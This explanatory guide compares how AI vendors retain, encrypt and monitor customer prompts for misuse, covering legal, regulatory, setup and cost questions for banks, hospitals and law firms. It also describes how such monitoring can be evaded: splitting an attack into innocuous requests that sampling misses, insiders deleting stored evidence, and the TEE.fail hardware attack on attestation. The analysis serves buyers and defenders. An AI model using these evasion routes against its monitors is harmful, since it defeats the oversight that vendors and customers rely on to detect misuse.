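Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice, so an opponent in court can't demand them. Lawyers also have a separate professional duty of confidentiality, which is broader and covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client, including information from other people.

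Showing a privileged document to an outsider can destroy the privilege. Courts make an exception for people who help the lawyer give advice, such as translators and some consultants, and law firms have long stored documents with cloud companies. Storing documents with a vendor under a strict contract is therefore unlikely to destroy the privilege by itself. As in banking, human review is riskier because the reviewer is looking for misuse, not helping the lawyer. It is unclear how courts would treat a single review of one flagged conversation, and few firms will want to take that risk.

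A vendor's terms can affect whether exchanges with a model are privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had used it on his own initiative. The judge also reasoned that the defendant could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the exchanges and disclose them to others. A law firm that uses a business account under a contract with strict confidentiality terms is in a much stronger position, so the case is a poor guide to EFS or PSP, though it is still a good reason to read the retention terms.

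The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) to learn who can access what they type into a generative AI tool and how the supplier will use it. If the tool learns from its users' inputs, one client's information might surface in work for another, so the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Neither vendor trains on business customers' data without permission, which removes that concern, but lawyers must still make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to the misuse log. State bars can set stricter rules.

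Unlike ZDR, customer-held storage creates a log in the customer's own account. This is a new problem for law firms and their clients, because a party to a lawsuit generally has to preserve and hand over relevant documents it controls. Privilege would protect much of a law firm's log but little of a retailer's or manufacturer's. An organisation that adopts customer-held storage should decide in advance how it will stop automatic deletion when a lawsuit begins and who will search the log.

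### The public sector

A US federal agency must formally authorise an information system before using it. For cloud services, it usually relies on FedRAMP, a government programme that assesses a service against one of several security levels so that each agency does not have to repeat the assessment. The higher levels are for more sensitive information, and classified material requires separate systems.

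An authorisation covers a defined set of components. If a vendor adds software that reads stored prompts to look for misuse, or starts sending alerts to a system outside that set, the agency has to check whether the existing assessment still applies. Storing the prompts in the agency's own authorised cloud account should make this easier, but the detection software still needs its own assessment because it reads those prompts.

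Some public bodies also face rules about which individuals may review their records. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, which covers material such as fingerprints and criminal histories, requires fingerprint-based background checks for people with unescorted access to unencrypted records. A police department could not let a vendor's reviewer open a detective's conversation without such a check, however careful the vendor was about confidentiality. If the department holds the encryption key and no outside person can read the text, it has far fewer people to check.

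Procurement rules cover what a vendor may do with government data. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from training publicly available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. The memorandum also asked agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor. Customer-held storage can help a little here, because an agency that changes vendors keeps its logs, though not the vendor's detection system.

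Public bodies must also keep records and release them on request. If an agency keeps its prompt logs in its own account instead of with the vendor, the logs may well count as agency records. A journalist could then ask to see them, and the agency might not be free to delete them after 30 days.

### Telecoms, manufacturing and retail

US telecom companies must protect customer proprietary network information, which includes whom a customer called, when and for how long. They can use suppliers, but they remain responsible for keeping these records confidential. A support agent's prompt about a disputed phone bill could put them into a misuse log.

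For manufacturers, the strictest rules are often export controls. Under the US arms regulations, letting a foreign national see controlled technical data can count as an export even if the person is in the United States. A defence supplier that uses a model to check a missile drawing therefore needs to know the nationality of anyone who might review the conversation and where the server is.

Retailers that take cards must follow the payment industry's security standard (PCI DSS), which card companies enforce through contracts. Merchants may not store the three- or four-digit security code after a payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. If a customer types that code into a shopping assistant and the misuse log records it, the retailer risks breaking this rule, whether the log is in the vendor's account or the retailer's. EFS and PSP can't prevent this, so the retailer has to remove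 the code before the prompt reaches the log.

### What supervisors said in 2026

Financial supervisors spent more of the year on attacks against banks than on what vendors do with banks' prompts. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that the dangers of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had privately asked banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, pressed banks to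 improve their recovery plans.

Regulators could cite recent cases. Anand and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. They also report that their sources expected regulators to pay more attention to banks' dependence on outside technology suppliers.

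UK authorities followed with more specific measures in November. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The practices they published with the warning are not binding. The Bank of England also plans to include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms would withstand a severe cyber incident, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A separate exercise will examine how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents happened at once.

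Supervisors are open to some use of these models by banks. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article for an information-sharing forum, describes how firms can use frontier AI for cyber defence by building a harness, the software around a model that controls what it can do. A bank that does this will send a vendor many prompts about weaknesses in the bank's own systems, and a misuse classifier may well flag them.

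No financial or health supervisor appears to have publicly accepted or objected to customer-held monitoring. Anthropic's announcement quotes customers and an industry body, but no regulator. The banking warnings about frontier AI do not settle whether a bank may use a Mythos-class model under a particular retention arrangement. Health supervisors seem to have said little comparable about frontier models, so hospitals are left to apply HIPAA's general rules.

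Supervisors will probably accept customer-held storage more readily than vendor-held storage because it gives fewer outsiders access. But it does little to address their concern about dependence on the vendor, because a bank that holds every log under its own key still can't use the model if the vendor suspends its account.

### Questions to settle before choosing a service

The four questions ARC's members worked on are a good start, but they leave out how long records are kept and who must be notified. A customer should get written answers to the following for each model and each way of buying it, because the terms differ.

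1. Who holds the data? A promise about prompts and responses may not cover everything else. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is running) and safety signals. The customer should also ask where each of these is stored, and whether its agreement with the vendor covers the detection software as well as the model.

2. Who holds the keys? The customer should find out whether anyone else has a copy, what the detection system can decrypt while it runs, and what happens to its access to the model if it withdraws the key. An organisation that doesn't qualify for EFS may still get some protection here, since Anthropic offers eligible customers their own encryption keys and logs of access to their data under ordinary 30-day retention.

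3. Who may read it? The answer should cover the vendor's staff, the cloud provider's staff and their subcontractors, and should list every exception, such as OpenAI's for flagged images. If the sector restricts readers by training, background check or nationality, the customer should apply those restrictions to its own alert team too.

4. How long is it kept? The customer needs the normal period, the events that extend it and proof of deletion at the end. Courts can override a vendor's schedule. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order reached ordinary API customers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but OpenAI said it did not affect those using ZDR. For records in its own account, the customer has to reconcile the vendor's minimum period with its own duties to keep or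 delete them.

5. Who must be notified, and how quickly? Before adoption, this may include clients whose contracts require notice of new suppliers. After an incident, the deadlines vary greatly. A US bank has 36 hours to tell its federal regulator once it determines that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. Under DORA, a firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. HIPAA gives a hospital up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell patients, though it must not delay unreasonably. Most misuse alerts won't trigger any of these duties, but the customer needs to know who will decide, and whether the vendor must report a failure in its own systems soon enough for the customer to meet the deadline.

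## Setting up Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The protection a customer gets from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) depends on which options the customer turns on and which company hosts the model. Three protections are optional: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption under the customer's own key, and review by software alone. A bank that wants to hold its own records and prevent anyone outside the bank from reading them needs all three.

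### One request from prompt to alert

Suppose a bank engineer pastes part of a payments program into a prompt and asks Claude Fable 5.2 why the program crashes. The bank buys directly from Anthropic and has turned on all three options.

The prompt goes to Anthropic's servers, where classifiers score it immediately. Only software reads the engineer's code at this stage. Customers cannot turn this check off. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on the models that need extra safeguards, the real-time classifiers and the usage policy apply to all traffic, even for customers whose text Anthropic does not store.

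The service then sends the prompt and response to a bucket (a container for files) in the bank's own cloud account. Anthropic calls these records Sealed Safety Data. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the transfer is complete. Until then, the provider's systems still hold the text. This period is probably short, but the bank should ask how long it could last if the bucket were unavailable. The bank decides which of its employees can open the records, and its own audit log records who has opened them.

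The service encrypts the records with the bank's key, which the bank doesn't have to hand over. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains how to set up customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) for data that Anthropic stores, and EFS probably works similarly. The customer creates a key in Amazon's key management service, then writes a policy that lets a single Anthropic identity encrypt and decrypt with it. Anthropic's uses of the key appear in the customer's audit log. Anthropic tells customers to copy the identity only from its published page, never from an email or chat message, because an impostor could supply a false one and gain permission to use the key.

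Such a policy grants access to anything operating under Anthropic's identity, whether a program or a person. The log shows that a decryption happened, but not whether anyone read the result. The bank therefore has to rely on Anthropic's word or an outside audit for assurance that only software reads the decrypted data.

Next, monitoring software examines the engineer's request together with the bank's other recent traffic, using a rolling window that drops the oldest records as new ones arrive. It checks for serious misuse, including work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The software apparently reads the records back out of the bucket, since Anthropic warns customers that their cloud provider will bill them for reads and for egress, the transfer of data out of their account. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, said in a statement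 for Anthropic's announcement that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". That can only be true of where the data is stored, because the model and the monitoring software both have to process it.

If a thief used the engineer's API key at night to ask about other banks' payment systems, the software might detect the pattern and create a Safety Case, Anthropic's name for its alert record. The bank's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to find those in the bank's own records.

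### What each option changes

All three options are off unless the customer asks for them. Without them, the June rule still applies, so Anthropic holds the records for 30 days under its own keys and its reviewers may open flagged conversations. On services that Amazon or Google runs, the cloud provider keeps the records instead.

A bank that uses customer-owned storage doesn't need another party to hold its data, but it has to secure a large store of sensitive text.

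A customer-managed key gives the customer a log of each decryption and a way to cut off access, even if Anthropic still holds the records. The key doesn't by itself keep Anthropic's reviewers from reading them, because Anthropic's systems can still decrypt them. It protects only data written after the customer attaches it. Earlier data stays under Anthropic's key, so Anthropic recommends attaching the customer's key to a new workspace, a part of the customer's account with its own settings. On Claude Enterprise, the chat product for large organisations, one key covers all users and turns off or changes some features for them. Anthropic suggests trying it in a separate organisation first.

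Fully automated review removes Anthropic's human reviewers. Anthropic documents human review as a separate setting from EFS storage, so a customer may be able to turn off human review while Anthropic still holds the records. This could be enough for a law firm that already stores documents with outside companies and worries mainly about who reads them. The firm's own staff would then have to sort real misuse from false alarms.

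### Withdrawing a key or deleting records

A customer can cut off access to the records in several ways. If it removes Anthropic's permission from the key policy, the monitoring software can no longer decrypt the records, but the customer's own staff still can. If it disables the key, nobody can read them until it re-enables the key. If it deletes the key permanently, the records are lost to everyone, including investigators who may need them.

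Any of these steps would end the monitoring that Anthropic requires for its strongest models, so the customer should expect to lose access to them. Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet the requirement. Less capable models should keep working because the requirement doesn't apply to them. Before setup, a bank should find out how quickly it would lose access, since an administrator could revoke the permission by mistake and stop a tool the fraud team uses every day.

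Deleting records early has a less visible effect. If a customer's bucket deletes everything after a week, the software has only a week of traffic to compare and may not detect a slow attack. A malicious insider who administers the bucket could also delete the evidence. The major cloud providers offer a lock that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a set date. Customers should use this lock if EFS permits it, and should give control of the bucket to people who don't use the model. Anthropic is likely to treat early deletion as a failure to meet its retention requirement, whatever the reason.

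### How long the records last

Customers should plan to keep records for 30 days, because EFS is a way to use the Covered Models and Anthropic requires at least 30 days for them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also gives a 30-day retention limit for EFS customers' traffic once a temporary exemption ends.

The rolling window can be shorter than the retention period but not longer, because the software can't review deleted records. It could, for example, look back over only the last ten days and leave older records for investigations. Before setting automatic deletion, a customer should check the exact minimum retention period in the setup instructions that Anthropic sends to eligible organisations.

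### What Anthropic learns and when its staff may look

EFS sends its alerts to the customer, but Anthropic probably learns something too, because it keeps its classifiers' results even under ZDR. A customer that buys directly should assume that Anthropic can see which account produced an alert and the type of suspected harm, even if its staff can't see the conversation. That would be enough for Anthropic to call the customer or restrict the account.

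Anthropic receives less data under Amazon's arrangement, because AWS stores and processes the prompts and responses retained on Bedrock and doesn't share them with Anthropic.

It is less clear what exceptions apply to flagged content. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's nor the cloud providers' staff can review conversations under EFS, and nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers. But a clause in Anthropic's documentation headed "Retention regardless of arrangement" allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, as its Claude Code terms do. The clause names ZDR and HIPAA arrangements but not EFS, although the same page lists EFS as a form of ZDR.

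The two could be consistent if Anthropic keeps flagged text without letting a person read it, or if the clause covers text flagged by the immediate check, before the transfer to the customer's bucket. In either case, Anthropic would still hold some of the customer's most sensitive conversations for much longer than a month. A law firm or hospital should not sign until the contract specifies whether the clause applies to EFS and whether it permits human review.

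Cloud providers have their own exceptions. If Bedrock detects an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, AWS may store the image, have a person examine it, and report it to the authorities.

### Eligible customers and covered models

Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, even when they buy through Bedrock. It describes EFS as a service for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. That description seems to fit nearly any hospital or bank, but a customer has to apply and wait for confirmation.

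Six models had Covered Model status by the November beta. Anthropic designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Fable models are generally available, but the Mythos models are open only to approved partners, so a customer needs that approval as well as EFS to use them. Anthropic's other models keep their existing terms, and an organisation that can do its work with those models doesn't need EFS.

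Eligible customers' temporary ZDR on the Fable models covers only their own internal business applications. A bank could use this exemption for a tool that helps its analysts, but on a plain reading it could not use it for a chatbot that answers its depositors. Some companies that build products on Claude may pass the exemption on to their own business customers if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

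On Bedrock the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. A bank that wants to hold its own records as soon as it ends has to finish its setup by then, or AWS will start to hold them. During the exemption, nobody stores these customers' text for comparison across requests. Anthropic believes effective detection requires stored data, but it evidently accepts the risk of going without it for a few months among organisations it has approved. This is only mild evidence against Anthropic's case for retention, because a short exception for known banks is much less dangerous than a permanent one for everybody.

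### Cloud variants

Different companies can operate the same model, even on one company's cloud. Google, for example, offers one version that it manages and another that Anthropic manages. The table combines Pogorelec's account of the beta with Anthropic's list of who processes the data.

| How the customer buys | Who processes the data | EFS in the November 2026 beta |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Available |
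| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Available |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Available |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not yet available |

When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, all the data stays inside that company's environment. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can therefore use Bedrock without giving another company its data. However, the bank has to trust Amazon's staff and systems to run Anthropic's detection properly.

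The beta works with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on the deployment. It does not yet support Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Until the beta supports Foundry, customers there can use the Fable models under 30-day retention or, if eligible, under the temporary exemption.

Anthropic also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec's list includes neither. When Claude Code connects through Anthropic's API, it follows its workspace's settings, so EFS should cover it there. A customer that mainly uses the Claude Enterprise chat app should confirm that the beta includes it.

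AWS's *Data retention*, written before the November beta, tells Bedrock customers to choose the "aws_review" mode before they use Fable 5 or 5.1. They set it separately in each region, and an organisation whose central policy permits only zero retention will find the models unavailable. AWS's other page mentions human review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged, whereas *Data retention* says AWS may review any request. Accounts that Anthropic has approved for zero data retention (ZDR) can choose it for the model.

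The storage location can also change unintentionally. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions when one is busy, AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed the request. A European bank that promised clients it would keep their data in Frankfurt would have to turn this routing off or limit it to permitted regions.

### What stops working under EFS

Anthropic said in September that none of the options would change the model's behaviour, the API's prices or its rate limits. But on Anthropic's own API, EFS customers can't submit new batches (large sets of requests that Anthropic processes later) or run Claude Managed Agents, the service in which Anthropic hosts an agent and keeps its sessions. Customers who turn off human review lose both functions too.

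A customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs on the Covered Models under EFS. This feature forces a response into a fixed format, and a hospital might use it to copy lab results from letters into a database. Without it, the hospital's software has to check the format and retry when the model gets it wrong.

Other functions keep working but fall outside EFS. This is more dangerous because a developer may not notice. Files a customer uploads to Anthropic's file store stay there until they expire or someone deletes them. Anthropic may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. The newest versions of its web search tool use code execution by default, so a developer has to change a setting to keep searches within EFS. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block requests that fall outside EFS, so a careful customer will block them in its own software.

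For hospitals, a function that qualifies for EFS may still fall outside the business associate agreement that HIPAA requires, as Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages does. The agreement also generally excludes beta functions unless Anthropic lists them, and EFS is in beta. A hospital should get written confirmation that its agreement covers the model, the monitoring and the way it buys them.

### What it costs

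Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and egress. The illustrative example below assumes ten million requests a month at 20 kilobytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total, with each record kept for a month. It uses the rates Amazon has long listed for standard S3 storage in its northern Virginia region, which customers should replace with current rates for their own region.

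| Monthly charge | Rate | Software reads each record once | Software reads each record daily for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, 200 GB | $0.023 per GB | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| Writes, 10 million | $0.005 per 1,000 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Reads | $0.0004 per 1,000 | $4.00 | $120.00 |
| Egress to the internet | $0.09 per GB | $18.00 | $540.00 |
| Total | | $76.60 | $714.60 |

Storage is the smallest charge or close to it, and the total depends mostly on how often the software rereads the records. Packing a thousand records into each file cuts the cost of writing them from $50 to 5 cents. If the software runs in the same Amazon region as the bucket, there is usually no egress charge. Amazon also charges about 3 cents for every 10,000 uses of an encryption key, so decrypting each record separately would add $30 to each pass through the records.

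Even the higher total is small compared with the price of the model. Twenty kilobytes of English is roughly 5,000 tokens, so ten million requests of that size come to about 50 billion tokens. At a deliberately low price of a dollar per million tokens, the model would cost $50,000 a month.

Agents could make the cloud bill much larger. Late in a long coding job, a request that carries the whole conversation so far can reach 800 kilobytes. If the average request were that size and the service stored each one in full, the bucket would hold 8 terabytes, and rereading it daily over the internet would cost about $21,600 a month in egress fees. A customer with many agents should therefore ask where the monitoring software runs before choosing a region for the bucket.

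Losing batch processing may cost more than any of this. Anthropic has long charged half its normal price for batch processing, so an insurer that summarises its claims in overnight batches would pay twice as much to summarise them through ordinary requests.

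## Setting up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and choosing between arrangements

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) stores less of the customer's text than Anthropic's EFS does. EFS appears to save every exchange with a covered model in the customer's bucket, while PSP writes a record only if a classifier refers an exchange for closer examination or a sampling rule selects it. A hospital using PSP therefore has fewer patient notes to protect, but the detection software has less to compare when an attack is split across several exchanges.

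OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the AI consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. PSP doesn't cover ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, as The Next Web noted, so it doesn't protect notes that a doctor pastes into a personal account.

### One request through PSP

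Suppose a virologist at a hospital asks an OpenAI model how a certain virus attaches to lung cells. OpenAI's ordinary classifiers check the exchange in isolation, as they already did under ZDR. If the classifiers don't refer it and the sampling rule doesn't select it, OpenAI discards the text and nothing goes into the hospital's storage.

If a classifier refers an exchange, the system encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the hospital's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete records sooner. Convective reports that OpenAI keeps no copy, only an index and a reference to the record's location.

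Later, detection software looks for patterns across the hospital's records. It presumably uses the index to find related records, fetches them from the hospital's storage, decrypts them and examines them together. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI's software still has to decrypt the virologist's question to scan it.

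If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the hospital receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use those two facts to decide on enforcement, so it could restrict the hospital's account without any OpenAI staff having read what the virologist wrote. They would see the text only if the hospital chose to share it in an appeal.

A court could also order OpenAI to produce the index. The index has to identify exchanges well enough for the software to find related ones, so it probably links an account to a time and a reason for selection, which reveals much less than a prompt would. The DeepLearning.AI article reported in September that neither vendor had addressed whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers.

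### What selective storage can miss

The sampling rate affects whether the system stores enough related requests to compare. Suppose, for example, that an attacker splits a task into eight requests, each so ordinary that no classifier refers it. If the system samples 1% of requests at random, there is a 92% chance that it stores none of the eight and about a 0.3% chance that it stores at least two, the minimum for comparing them. Even at a sampling rate of 10%, the chance of storing at least two is only 19%.

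These figures probably make PSP look worse than it is. A sensible sampling rule would take more from accounts already under suspicion, and a classifier can refer anything slightly unusual if the only consequence is an encrypted record in the customer's own storage. Random samples serve a different purpose, giving the software a baseline for normal use of an account. OpenAI can also keep classifier scores for requests whose text it discards. Still, the vendors say they store data mainly because of patient attackers who divide the work well, and these attackers are the most likely to leave few records under PSP.

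The customer can't rely on these records for its own investigations either. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that PSP is not "an enterprise forensic record", and OpenAI has not claimed that it is. If an alert is about one of the virologist's questions, the earlier ones may never have been stored. A hospital that wants the whole conversation has to log it in its own software and protect that second set of records.

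### Setting up the storage and the keys

A customer first needs OpenAI's approval for ZDR. The customer then creates the storage, gives OpenAI's system access to it and sets the deletion rules. The customer also chooses whether to manage its own encryption keys. If it doesn't, OpenAI's system can decrypt the records by itself once it has fetched them.

PSP probably follows the same pattern as Enterprise Key Management, OpenAI's general service for customer-managed keys. In that service, OpenAI generates a data key, which encrypts the text. The customer's own key system then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the customer's control, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key beside the text. To read the text later, OpenAI has to ask the customer's system to decrypt the data key, and it can't read the text if the customer refuses.

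A refusal may not take effect immediately. In its technical guidance on keys, OpenAI gives a rotation interval of 24 hours for the data keys it uses to encrypt and one hour for those it uses to decrypt. Its systems could probably keep using a data key they had already unlocked until the hour ended. The delay hardly matters for an ordinary change of supplier, but a bank should plan for it in case it has to withdraw its key during a break-in.

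Convective says that with customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a PSP record. This suggests that decryption needs both keys, in which case the customer might be unable to open the records in its own bucket without OpenAI's help. A customer should settle this before signing, because otherwise its investigators may discover the problem only when they get their first alert.

An administrator can choose a different retention setting for each project or turn the controls off for one of them. A bank could therefore have ZDR for the organisation while a single project sends loan files into OpenAI's ordinary logs without the bank's compliance staff noticing.

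Owning the bucket also doesn't determine where the model runs. OpenAI offers regional storage in ten places, including the UK, Canada and Japan, but regional processing only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A London bank can keep its records in the UK, but OpenAI may process the prompts elsewhere. Regional service adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

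### OpenAI's five arrangements

OpenAI has five alternatives to its default 30-day abuse monitoring logs, and their names are a poor guide to how they differ.

Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's text out of those logs but leaves every function working, including functions that need to store text. OpenAI calls the text these functions store "application state". For example, a law firm's research assistant can still save Monday's conversation so that a lawyer can resume it on Thursday, but OpenAI still holds that conversation.

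ZDR also keeps text out of the abuse logs, and it stops OpenAI's main text functions from saving responses, so the law firm's own software would have to save Monday's conversation and send it again on Thursday. ZDR doesn't cover some functions, such as batch processing, fine-tuning and hosted agents, which may store text even when the customer has turned ZDR on. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, to speed up repeated prompts.

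ZDR with PSP adds monitoring across requests, using records in storage that the customer controls. The same functions remain outside it.

Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, moves storage to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI may keep flagged text and a sample of other requests in encrypted logs, but its staff may not read them unless the law requires it. OpenAI promises encryption in its short definition of the arrangement but doesn't specify who holds the key, so customers should not assume that the arrangement includes the customer-held keys OpenAI was working on in August. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix A of its PSP white paper for details.

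Safety Retention is the only one of the five arrangements that allows OpenAI to review text because its classifiers have flagged it as a possible violation. OpenAI may keep the flagged text and have a person read it. Safety Retention doesn't change how OpenAI treats the customer's other text.

### When OpenAI can change a customer's arrangement

An approved customer can choose between Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR, but OpenAI can withdraw either for particular models with written notice. The customer must then use those models under Private Retention or Safety Retention, or stop using them.

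OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent a severe risk, but its terms set no such condition for Private Retention. This difference makes sense because only Safety Retention lets staff read the text.

But Safety Retention is broader than that test suggests. Once OpenAI imposes it because of a severe risk, reviewers may read anything a classifier flags as a possible breach of the usage policies or the customer's agreement. If one researcher's work on viruses led OpenAI to place a hospital under Safety Retention, a reviewer could also read a psychiatrist's notes that a classifier had flagged for a different reason. The hospital should try to negotiate a narrower clause.

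A move to another arrangement can also change which functions are covered. ZDR covers live voice, image generation and embeddings (the numerical representations that search tools use). Private Retention and Safety Retention cover only OpenAI's two main text functions and its Decisions API. A bank with a telephone assistant should find out what would happen to the assistant before OpenAI sends a notice. It should also ask for a minimum notice period, since the published terms don't specify one.

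These rights weaken OpenAI's promise to preserve ZDR, but the promise still has some value. OpenAI has to act model by model and warn the customer first, and Private Retention still prevents its staff from accessing the text in nearly every case.

### Suspected child sexual abuse images

OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under all these arrangements. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and a person may review any image the classifier flags.

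This matters most to hospitals, because doctors sometimes have legitimate reasons to photograph children's bodies. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account after flagging pictures he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. A children's hospital should assume that an outside reviewer may see a wrongly flagged clinical photograph, and might reasonably keep these photographs out of general-purpose models.

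### Private Inference

PSP limits what OpenAI's staff can see, but the customer mostly has to trust OpenAI to enforce this on its own servers. OpenAI wants Private Inference to let customers check this. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced it on 29 September and announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Private Inference and ZDR with PSP as the two parts of a product called Private Intelligence, and reports that OpenAI had not published a price.

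Ordinary encryption protects text in storage and as it crosses a network, but a server has to decrypt the text to work on it. An administrator with full control of the server could then copy the text from memory. Confidential computing runs the work in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that this is meant to keep the data even from a provider with full administrative control of the machine. Apple and Meta use the approach for some of their consumer AI features.

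The customer still needs to know that the protected area exists and what is running in it. Attestation provides evidence of this, typically in four steps:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing any part of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer trusts.
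4. If they match, the customer's software sends the prompt in a form that only this protected area can decrypt.

Attestation therefore shows that a genuine chip is running particular software, but not that the software is safe. A program that copied every prompt to an outside server would still have a valid fingerprint. Somebody has to inspect the code, so a bank would probably need an auditor or a vendor that publishes its code.

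The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they tapped the memory connection on Intel and AMD processors to read secrets from protected areas, then used those secrets to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a remote hacker wouldn't have. But the company that runs the servers has that access, and Private Inference is meant to protect customers from that company. Private Inference would still make secret access much harder for an ordinary employee, who can't easily attach equipment to a machine in a data centre.

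OpenAI can detect misuse without giving up this protection by running the classifier inside the protected area, where it reads the prompt and releases only a category and severity. To compare requests over time, the system can encrypt the records so that only attested detection software can obtain the key. This would improve on an ordinary key policy, which releases the key to anything running under the vendor's identity, because the customer could check which program was requesting it. OpenAI hasn't shown that the pilot works exactly this way, but nothing about confidential computing prevents it.

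The harder problems concern maintenance and mistakes. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but acknowledges unsolved difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. Vendors have to change their classifiers as attackers change their methods, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If customers had to approve every version, a vendor couldn't respond quickly to a new attack. If they accepted new versions automatically, the fingerprint would protect them only if somebody later checked what had changed.

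A bank can't plan around Private Inference yet, because OpenAI has given no date for general availability. Private Inference is in alpha, and OpenAI turns off alpha and beta features when a customer uses its own encryption keys. A bank in the pilot would probably have to test it in a separate project without those keys, preferably on invented data.

### How Google and Microsoft monitor

Google's rules depend on how the customer buys Gemini. According to its 2025 documentation, Google kept prompts and responses from the Gemini API for developers for 55 days to monitor for abuse. On Vertex AI, its platform for business customers, Google ran automated classifiers and logged prompts only if it found suspicious activity that needed investigation. It could keep those prompts for up to 30 days in the customer's chosen region, and authorised employees could read them.

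Many large organisations were exempt from that logging. Google applied it only to customers that were on its standard online terms and did not pay by invoice, and even they could request an exemption. A bank that paid by invoice therefore had something close to ZDR without asking for it. But some functions had their own rules. For example, if a customer connected Gemini to Google Search, Google kept the prompts for 30 days, and the customer could not turn this off.

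Microsoft runs its own monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure and does not give OpenAI the prompts or responses. As Microsoft described the system in 2025, classifiers score the content, and other software looks for patterns such as how often and how severely an account triggers the classifiers. If the account looks suspicious, Microsoft selects a sample of its prompts and responses for review. A model normally reviews the sample, but authorised employees can also read it. For services in the European Economic Area, those employees are located there.

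Customers with sensitive data can apply for Microsoft's version of modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it doesn't store their text for abuse review and no person reads it, although a model may still check each exchange as it happens. Customers can confirm the change in their Azure settings, where the ContentLogging property should be "false".

Microsoft's approach is a practical example of detecting misuse mostly from scores, so it shares their weakness against well-divided attacks.

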